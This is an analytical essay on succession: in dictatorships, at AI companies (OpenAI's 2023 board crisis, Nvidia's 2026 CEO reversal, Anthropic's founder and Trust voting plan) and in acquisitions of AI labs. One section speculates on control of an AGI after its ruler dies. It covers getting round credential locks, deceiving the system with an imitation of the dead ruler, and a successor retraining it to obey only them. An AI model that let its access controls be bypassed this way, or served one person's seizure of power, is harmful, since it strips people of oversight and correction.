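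- If the ruler names an heir, supporters know whom to rally around. But the heir now gains from the ruler's death, and attracts followers who could help to bring it about.

Tullock's answer was for the ruler to choose an heir young enough to gain more by waiting than by attempting a coup. Suppose the ruler expects to live another 15 years, and a coup would have a 60 per cent chance of success, with the plotter killed if it fails. A son with 50 years to live can expect 35 years in power if he waits, but only 30 (60 per cent of 50) if he attempts a coup now. A brother with 20 years to live can expect 5 years if he waits and 12 if he attempts a coup.

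Kokkonen and Sundell tested this idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others the elite elected the monarch, usually from the royal family, or the throne passed to the ruler's next-oldest brother.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects | Next brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
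| Deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state and found that the risk of deposition under primogeniture was only about a third of the risk under election. They compared within states because kings who were already secure may have been the only ones able to impose primogeniture. Brothers were the most dangerous heirs, so a ruler may be safer with no clear heir than with one of similar age.

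Succession rules are only part of the explanation. Abramson and Velasco found in *Time is Power* that the successors of long-reigning European monarchs were less likely to lose the throne, and that this effect was at least as large as the effect of succession rules. Primogeniture also had a drawback, since it put eldest sons on the throne whether or not they could rule. States that adopted it were at first more vulnerable to foreign enemies, and took two or three centuries to become less vulnerable.

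Modern dictators who are not monarchs sometimes hand power to their sons too. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) compiled data on 258 such rulers since the Second World War and found 22 cases in which a son might have taken over. In seven of these, the ruler had come to power before the ruling party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the fifteen cases where the party came first, only three sons took office, because the party usually supplied the next leader. Brownlee argues that an elite with no experience of choosing a ruler prefers a son to an open fight. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Tullock's argument.

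Most dictators put off choosing a successor, and recent cases show why. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept the chairmanship of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe appeared to be preparing his wife to succeed him, and the army removed him.

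### What usually follows the death

Without an agreed heir, one might expect chaos when the ruler dies. It is rare, according to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), in which Kendall-Taylor and Frantz summarise the research behind *When Dictators Die*. They looked at all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012:

| | After a death in office | After other exits |
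|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Mass protests were also much less common after a death. Part of the contrast is expected, because the "other exits" include leaders who lost power to coups and revolts. Still, only about ten of the 79 regimes whose leaders died in office fell within a year, and about three of those ten gave way to a democracy.

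Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by the incentives of the elite the ruler leaves behind. These people chose to support the ruler rather than rebel, and they would lose their privileges if the regime fell, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a replacement. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite gave it to the prime minister instead, with little upheaval.

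About 22 per cent of personalist regimes collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 per cent of dictatorships with a strong party or another established way to handle the succession. Those that fall seldom become democracies, because long-serving rulers tend to weaken the parties, courts and civil society that a democracy would need. *After Putin* reports that democracy followed within a year in only 8 per cent of cases where a personalist ruler aged 65 or over left office after at least twenty years, whether by death or otherwise. Repression tended to ease over the next five years, but it had usually increased towards the end of the ruler's time in power.

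### How much the individual ruler matters

A regime can survive its ruler and still change what it does. To measure how a change of leader affects economic growth, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They chose these deaths because their timing has little to do with the economy, while other changes of leader may be caused by a recession. For the 57 such deaths since 1945 with enough data, the study compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of death.

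Growth varies anyway, so they had to work out how much change to expect by chance. If yearly growth fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders also affect growth, the variance rises to

2σ²/5 + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here θ is the extra yearly growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ measures how similar successive leaders are. The variance around the 57 deaths was 31 per cent higher than expected by chance. With σ at 6 percentage points and no similarity between successive leaders, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 16 per cent richer over a decade.

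Two checks support the design. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and when Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared.

The result came from autocrats, for whom θ was about 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, though the sample included few of them. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes with them. Growth changed more than usual after a leader's death, but it was about as likely to fall as to rise. A country's policies seem to depend heavily on who rules it when no party restrains the ruler.

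Jones and Olken later used assassination attempts in a similar way, comparing countries whose ruler died with countries whose ruler survived. Once somebody has fired at a ruler, whether the ruler dies is largely a matter of luck. Comparing countries that had an attempt with countries that did not would mislead, because attempts are more likely in troubled times. Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than countries whose autocrat survived, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008). Killing democratic leaders had no such effect.

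This can be true despite the finding that natural deaths rarely lead to democracy. A country may move towards democracy and still remain far from it. A ruler who survives an assassination attempt may also become more repressive, which would widen the gap between countries where attempts succeed and those where they fail. Finally, assassins tend to strike where opposition already exists, whereas a ruler who dies naturally often leaves a united elite.

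### The Soviet Union in 1953

Joseph Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953 and died on 5 March without an agreed heir. Hours before his death, his colleagues divided the main posts among themselves. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrenty Beria took over an interior ministry that now included the secret police, and Nikolai Bulganin became defence minister. Nikita Khrushchev kept his place in the party secretariat, which handled appointments. Malenkov left the secretariat nine days later, and Khrushchev became its senior member.

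The new leaders began to reverse Stalin's policies almost at once. On 27 March they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. On 4 April they admitted that the police had fabricated a plot by Kremlin doctors. They also dropped Stalin's resistance to a compromise in the Korean War, which ended in an armistice in July. Stalin himself had been the obstacle to these changes. The men who made them had served under him, and Beria, who had run much of his terror, pushed for several of them.

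After Stalin died in March 1953, the other Soviet leaders all feared Beria because he commanded the police and its troops. Khrushchev persuaded Malenkov and Bulganin to move against him. On 26 June, they held a meeting in the Kremlin at which a group of armed army officers arrested Beria. His large force did not help him, because his rivals needed only a few armed men in the room with him. The regime executed him in December.

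Beria had also supervised the Soviet nuclear weapons programme since 1945. After his arrest, his colleagues accused him of approving the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them. A new ministry took over the programme, and its scientists carried out the test on 12 August 1953. The programme had lost both Stalin and Beria within four months but continued, much as the American one had after Roosevelt's death.

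The bargain among Stalin's heirs broke down, but the Soviet regime outlasted both Malenkov and Khrushchev. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount, the party leadership forced Malenkov out in February 1955 and removed Khrushchev in 1964.

### China in 1976

Mao Zedong's experience with naming heirs illustrates the crown-prince problem. The 1969 party constitution named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as his successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of plotting to kill Mao.

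When Mao died on 9 September 1976, his latest chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, was premier and the party's first vice-chairman. Hua's main rivals were four radicals, including Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. The four controlled much of the press and had armed supporters in Shanghai. Hua had more useful allies in Ye Jianying, the defence minister, and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the unit that guarded the leaders. On 6 October, Hua and his allies summoned three of the radicals to a meeting, where Wang's guards arrested them. Other guards arrested Jiang at home. The radicals' supporters in Shanghai were a thousand kilometres away and never fought.

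Policy changed more slowly in China than in Moscow. Hua owed his position to Mao and promised in early 1977 to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed in 1976, returned to office in July 1977, and by the end of 1978 he had more power than Hua and was turning the country towards markets. Jones and Olken report that China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. One country's record is not enough to show that Mao's death caused the difference, but it is hard to imagine Mao approving Deng's reforms.

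### China after 2018

Deng's generation tried to prevent another Mao. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and by the 2000s the party's top leaders were expected to step down after about ten years. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency has little power. Xi Jinping's authority comes from leading the party and its military commission, and neither post had a formal term limit. The change mattered because it showed the elite that Xi did not intend to step down after the customary ten years.

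The party has set its next congress for the second half of 2027, as Loo (2026) reports in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Most observers expect Xi, who will then be 74, to receive a fourth term as party leader. He has not designated a successor. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), say that naming an heir would empower a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control or predict, which is almost exactly Herz's dilemma. Deputy premier Ding Xuexiang, 64, is a possible successor, but there is no firm evidence that Xi has chosen him.

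Xi's purges have also removed many of the people who would have to manage a sudden succession. The military commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Of the 205 full members elected to the party's Central Committee in 2022, only 162 attended its October 2026 meeting, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). China still has a ruling party with about a hundred million members, which puts it among the regimes that usually survive a leader's death. But with no named heir, the party's top bodies would have to agree on a successor while many of their members are missing.

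### If the dead ruler controlled an AGI

No ruler has yet died in control of an AGI, so any account of what would happen is inference. The inner circle would normally choose the successor. Regimes survive a ruler's death because many powerful people want to keep their positions and can strike a bargain. A ruler who had replaced generals, police chiefs and ministers with AI might leave only relatives, bodyguards and engineers, and historical survival rates would then overstate the regime's chances of surviving.

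The successor's control over the AGI would depend on how the ruler had controlled access. If only the ruler's personal credentials could authorise new training or military use, the weights and computers would still be there, but nobody could legitimately command the system. If the engineers could get round this restriction, they would have a large say in who ruled next. If they could not, the AGI might continue its existing tasks with nobody able to correct it.

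A spare key would prevent the ruler's death from cutting off access to the AGI, but whoever held it would effectively be the designated successor. The ruler could instead split the key among seven people so that any four could restore access together. However, four of them could plot to take over early, and purges could make the key unrecoverable. If each member of China's Central Military Commission had held one share in 2022, the two who remain on the commission could not restore access unless somebody had reissued the others' shares.

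The developers of an AGI loyal to a named ruler must decide whom it obeys after the ruler dies. It might obey nobody, or keep following the ruler's last instructions, so that the ruler's policies outlive the ruler. It might also transfer its loyalty to a named heir. That heir would be more dangerous to the ruler than any in Tullock's account, because the heir would gain control of the AGI when the ruler died, without needing followers. The ruler could have the AGI watch the heir, which might deter a plot.

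The system would also need a reliable way to detect the ruler's death. Officials in Uzbekistan tried to hide Karimov's illness from the public. Aides who could hide a death from an AGI and imitate the ruler's voice and writing could govern in the ruler's name for as long as the deception lasted.

With AGI, the first winner might also be much harder to remove. Beria's rivals had sixteen weeks to organise against him, and Deng took about two years to overtake Hua. A successor who gained full access to an AGI on the first day could use it to watch every rival and retrain it to obey no one else, perhaps within days.

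## How founders and chief executives of AI companies leave or stay

A company's directors can dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote, whereas a dictator's colleagues often have to wait for his death or arrange his arrest. The dismissal does not always last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within five days. Jensen Huang resigned from the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 and returned eleven days later.

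### Who can remove a chief executive

Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them at almost any time. Shareholders cannot do so directly, but they elect the directors and can replace enough of them to get the decision they want. A founder with a majority of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, is nearly safe from dismissal because he could vote out directors who dismissed him. He can also choose the directors who will appoint his successor.

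Staff and financiers usually have no vote on who runs the company, but they can make a decision very damaging to the company. In June 2017 five large investors in Uber, who together held only about 40 per cent of the votes, demanded that its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. He did so within a day.

Pressure from staff can also protect a chief executive. Suppose a board thinks that a replacement would raise the company's value by 10 per cent, but that key staff might leave in protest, which would halve it. If the chance of a walkout is 10 per cent, the expected gain from a dismissal is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 8 per cent. The board should expect a loss whenever the chance is above one in six. A chief executive can thus become harder to remove by winning the staff's personal loyalty, without running the company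 any better.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Few boards have been as free to act as OpenAI's. A non-profit controlled the commercial business, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

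On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Weekend talks about Altman's return failed, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

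Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept a seat.

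OpenAI's board had the legal right to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but little influence over the other layers of control. Microsoft supplied the company's computers and had a licence to use its models, and the staff had the knowledge needed to build the next ones. If all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company that could do very little.

The staff's revolt resembled a coup as Naunihal Singh describes it, because each person's best choice depended on what the others would do. An engineer who walked out alone would have given up a good job and valuable shares. Microsoft's offer made leaving together fairly safe. Staying under the old board also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

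The directors weakened their own position by telling Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, having no permanent successor ready and giving the staff almost no evidence for their accusation. Toner offered details in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors might have succeeded if they had prepared their case and found a respected successor, but they would still have needed Microsoft's cooperation, or at least its neutrality.

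The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. The board could still legally dismiss him, but its directors knew that most of those who had done so in 2023 had lost their own seats.

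Several senior people left OpenAI in 2026, and Brockman, who was president again, took on a larger role while Altman remained chief executive. Such changes shift day-to-day authority without a shareholder vote. They also affect the succession, because a board that suddenly needed a new chief executive would probably look first at someone already running much of the company.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

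Nvidia makes most of the chips on which other companies train and run AI, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, influences the computing available to nearly everyone who might build AGI. Huang co-founded the company and had run it for 33 years when Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* reported in January 2026 that nobody was in line to follow him.

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. The board appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

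Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Huang had admitted to extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom some people suspected of spying. He disputes that she was a Chinese agent. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October was a record $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent on the year before.

On 17 November, Huang offered to come back. That evening Jones told financial analysts that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Hanson 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). Jones said Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour that did not meet the company's code of conduct.

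Current and former staff, investors and others in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, signed a petition for Huang's return. President Trump, who is personally close to Huang, also called for it, most recently on the evening of 22 November. The next morning, the same board that had turned Huang down reinstated him, again unanimously.

Nvidia gave two reasons for Huang's return. After several meetings with him, the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

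Trump described his part in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in two ways. He said that the board had first asked him for an assurance about national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*). But he also told CNBC, "I convinced them. I made the deal" (ABC News, 2026, *'I made the deal'*). He called the decision essential for the company and the economy (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*).

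Those two accounts describe different kinds of influence. On the first, a company whose chips are subject to export controls had good reason to ask whether the government regarded its chief executive as a security risk. On the second, if the president talked the directors into a decision they had rejected six days earlier, he in effect chose the head of a private company without any legal power to do so. Nvidia's statement supports the first account. The quick reversal is consistent with the second, but the petition and the investors may have mattered as much as Trump did.

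Chief executives also cannot rely on the president's favour to keep their jobs. In August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign immediately, then praised him after they met four days later. If boards come to treat the president's opinion as decisive, control of AI companies could shift when that opinion changes or a new president takes office.

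Neither Altman nor Huang returned because of voting shares. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023, and Huang owned only a few per cent of Nvidia. The two cases differ mainly in what happened to the people above each man.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | The board dismissed him | He resigned and the board accepted |
| Time until the decision to bring him back | Within 5 days | 11 days |
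| Interim chief executives | Two | One |
| Who pressed for his return | Staff, Microsoft, other investors | Staff, investors, the US president |
| Effect on the board | Three of the four directors who dismissed him left | The new chair stayed |

Huang returned under closer supervision than before. He now has a chair above him, and a committee of independent directors is still investigating the suspected foreign intelligence effort against him. Another new committee oversees export controls and national security, and Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer. But if the investigation turned up something serious, the directors would have to remove a man they had just declared fit to lead, against the wishes of many staff and perhaps of the president.

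### Anthropic's written succession plan

OpenAI and Nvidia improvised, but Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 sets out in advance who will choose the board as the founders leave. The board appoints the chief executive, so the filing doesn't name a future one, but it largely determines who will make the appointment.

The seven co-founders hold their special Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share keeps 50.1 per cent of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among holders of the ordinary Class A shares, so the public shareholders then decide.

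The plan then has three stages:

1. While at least three founders remain in the LLC, they keep their majority on general matters, alongside a Trust that elects most of the board.
2. Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, the Class F share disappears. The Trust's Class T share does not expire, so it still elects most of the board, while holders of Class A shares presumably elect the rest. The board also splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Such a staggered board slows down anyone who tries to take it over.
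3. If the Trust loses its share, even to somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the rules on its public benefit purpose.

The first stage could last a very long time. Suppose each founder has a 3 per cent chance of leaving each year, the rate assumed earlier for founders in general, and that they leave independently of one another. After ten years, each founder has a 74 per cent chance of still being there, and the chance that at least three of the seven remain is about 98 per cent. The chance that at least three remain is 84 per cent after twenty years and 58 per cent after thirty. If the yearly rate of leaving is 10 per cent instead, that chance is 46 per cent after ten years.

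Founders sometimes leave together. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at about the same time to start the company, and another serious disagreement could split the group. If five of them left close together, the founders would lose their majority of the votes within months.

Fewer people can also come to control the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes without that share lapsing. A majority of seven founders is four, but if the rule counts only those who remain, two could direct the whole share once the group is down to three.

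The last stage offers the weakest protection. Delaware law treats directors of a public benefit corporation as having met their duty to weigh its purpose if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty. A new holder of the Trust's share could therefore pick directors who cared little about the mission, and those directors would only have to justify their decisions reasonably well.

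### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops notes, though unpublished agreements may add rules. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance, but not one focused on AI safety.

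Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions themselves, but the directors they have chosen could try to stop them.

Accounts of who can overrule the Trust differ, partly because they describe different documents. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's charter of September 2026 has no such provision. According to loops, the charter allows the Trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trustees and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder agree. He presumes that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, contains a way to bypass the trustees.

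Both the 2023 disclosure and the September charter predate the employees' votes, which Anthropic attached to new Class E shares when it listed. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust, but only with the employees' support. This reading is the better guide to the current position because it takes those votes into account.

If so, Anthropic has turned the kind of power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 into a formal vote. Suppose the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff objected. Instead of threatening to join a competitor, the staff could vote with the founders against the Trust, and a new board could reinstate him. A vote would be less chaotic than a walkout, but it would make a dismissal easier to reverse, even when the directors had good reasons they could not make public.

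The Trust's directors would first need enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, and with one of their seats vacant in October 2026, they could only have tied. His casting vote does not apply when he has a conflict of interest, as he presumably would over his own dismissal. But a tie would still defeat the motion unless the conflict also barred him from voting. A vacant seat, which only the trustees can fill, can therefore protect a chief executive as effectively as a change in the rules could.

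### The case for and against Anthropic's plan

Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If careful development sometimes means delaying a profitable product, a chief executive who answers to ordinary investors may be removed before doing so. The founders' votes make such a delay possible, and the trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, can outvote the founders' directors if the founders themselves give in to commercial pressure. The plan also ensures that a bad quarter or a fall in the share price is not enough by itself to put somebody else in charge.

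Investors in technology companies have often done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept fewer votes, so founder control may not have caused the difference. Three years is also too short to show what happens when founders grow old, lose interest or have to be replaced.

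Critics object that a small group chooses its own successors. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders elect some directors, and the trustees elect the rest and one another. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board committee that handles nominations. Stock exchange rules normally reserve such committees for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of the board.

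The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2 per cent and still have 50.1 per cent of the votes. Giving away the equity weakens their motive to put profit before the mission, but it also means they would bear little of the financial loss if they ran the company badly.

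A fixed expiry date would limit this risk. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless shareholders renew them. Anthropic's founders lose theirs only when enough of them leave the LLC, which is largely up to them. But if AGI arrives by 2033, seven years after the listing, a seven-year limit could give investors control of general votes just when the pressure to profit from the system is greatest. The Trust would then be the main safeguard, and it has yet to show whether it would dismiss a chief executive whom the founders and staff wanted to keep.

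## Acquisitions of AI labs and what becomes of promised independence

Anthropic's founders wrote their protections into the company's charter while they still controlled it. Founders who agree to sell their company have to get protections from the buyer instead. The buyer typically promises that the laboratory will run its own affairs, or that nobody will use its work for certain purposes. (Unwanted offers work differently, because the buyer goes over the board's head.)

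### What the buyer gets, and which promises bind it

In most acquisitions the buyer purchases the company's shares. The company keeps its weights, computers, contracts and debts, while the buyer gains the right to choose its directors. Nearly all the layers of control can therefore pass to the buyer in a day. But staff can still resign, and some suppliers, such as the cloud provider of the fictional company Tarn, can withdraw when the owner changes.

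How far a promise of independence binds the buyer depends on its form:

- **A term in the charter** binds the company until its shareholders change the charter. A buyer who owns all the shares can do that alone, unless somebody else holds a share with a veto.
- **A contract** binds the buyer if the other party is willing and able to sue. The laboratory itself is a poor choice of other party, because after the sale the buyer appoints the directors who would have to bring the case.
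- **A public statement** usually binds nobody. A regulator may punish a company for misleading it or the public, but a company that honestly changes its mind is generally free to do so.

### DeepMind's agreement with Google

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, puts the price at $600 million. DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, but Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep the laboratory separate.

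According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and put any AGI that DeepMind built under an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on this board, whose membership was still secret in 2019. The founders also said that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

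Hodson's source believed that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but whether it did depends on who signed it. If DeepMind was the only party besides Google, Google owned the other party after the sale. If the founders signed as individuals, they could have sued, but they would have been suing the company that funded their research. They also had money at stake. Hassabis's shares were probably worth about £100 million, and Alphabet had reportedly delayed the founders' payouts by two years.

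DeepMind's health division was an early test of promised independence. Its app, Streams, warned hospital doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would absorb the division, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. A review panel of outside experts could criticise the move but could not stop it. The hospitals' contracts, however, could move to Google only with their consent. Most agreed in 2019, but the hospital trust in Yeovil did not sign.

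### The end of the talks and the merger with Google Brain

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board would review DeepMind's work. Since the board was made up mostly of Google executives, it could hardly protect DeepMind from Google, though it could restrain DeepMind. Alphabet had only been negotiating, so nobody could force it to grant the separation.

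In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis took charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, and told staff that the merger would speed up their work and simplify decisions, according to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. The merger gave him more staff and computing power, but the laboratory then built Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products, which made a later separation much harder. Hassabis supported the merger, although he and his co-founders were probably the only people who could have enforced the promise to keep DeepMind separate.

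Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind from Hassabis in August 2026 as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, without the title of chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three engineers described this as a further loss of independence. A Google spokesperson said the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. The Information thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind from day to day. Hassabis's message to staff supports that view, saying that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

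Google's position on military work shows how little a public statement can bind a company. In 2018 it publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it deleted the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. In May some of the London staff began a campaign for a union, which Google declined to recognise voluntarily. Recognition might not give staff an enforceable promise, because British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless it states otherwise in writing.

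### WhatsApp under Facebook

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that it would "remain autonomous and operate independently". In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers with Facebook.

Users could not enforce Koum's statement, but Facebook had also told the European Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known such matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million in 2017. The fine was less than 1 per cent of the purchase price, and the Commission left the acquisition in place.

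WhatsApp's other co-founder, Brian Acton, had a contract that allowed him to collect all his remaining shares early if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without his consent. When he raised the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring the idea. Acton left in 2017 without suing and gave up about $850 million. Even if he had sued and won, the clause would have compensated him but would not have stopped Facebook from breaking its promise. WhatsApp began showing advertisements in 2025.

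Facebook kept the end-to-end encryption that WhatsApp finished introducing in 2016, which prevents the company from reading messages. Even without a legal duty, an owner may keep a feature if removing it would drive users away.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can get much of what it wants from a laboratory without buying it, by hiring its leaders and best researchers and paying for a licence to use its technology. The payment compensates the laboratory's investors, who still own what remains of the laboratory. Suleyman, who had left Google in 2022 to co-found the AI company Inflection, took part in one of the first large deals of this kind.

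| Deal | Reported payment | Who left | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Suleyman, another co-founder and most of about 70 staff | The company and its chatbot, Pi |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and about 30 researchers | Most of the staff and the chatbot service |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive and a few colleagues | Most of the staff and the data-labelling business |
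| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | The coding product, the brand and most of the staff |

The companies left behind fared differently. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and Character.AI relied more on other developers' models. Windsurf had expected to join OpenAI, but the deal fell through, reportedly because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Three days after Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the coding company Cognition bought the rest of the business.

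The Scale AI deal was different because Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in non-voting shares. Scale remained legally independent, but Meta's rivals, for whom it prepared training data, no longer trusted it with their plans. Google and OpenAI cut back or ended their work with Scale. A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees.

These deals can also fail to transfer a laboratory's commitments to the buyer. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, so its directors had a duty to weigh a public purpose. That duty did not carry over to Microsoft when Inflection's researchers moved there. A non-exclusive licence also lets the seller keep using the technology, so, like the theft of weights, it increases the number of holders.

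The benefit a buyer gets from hiring people may not last. Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI co-founder who became a joint leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, as Nolan notes. Google kept the licence and the work he had done there, but OpenAI gained his knowledge less than two years after the deal.

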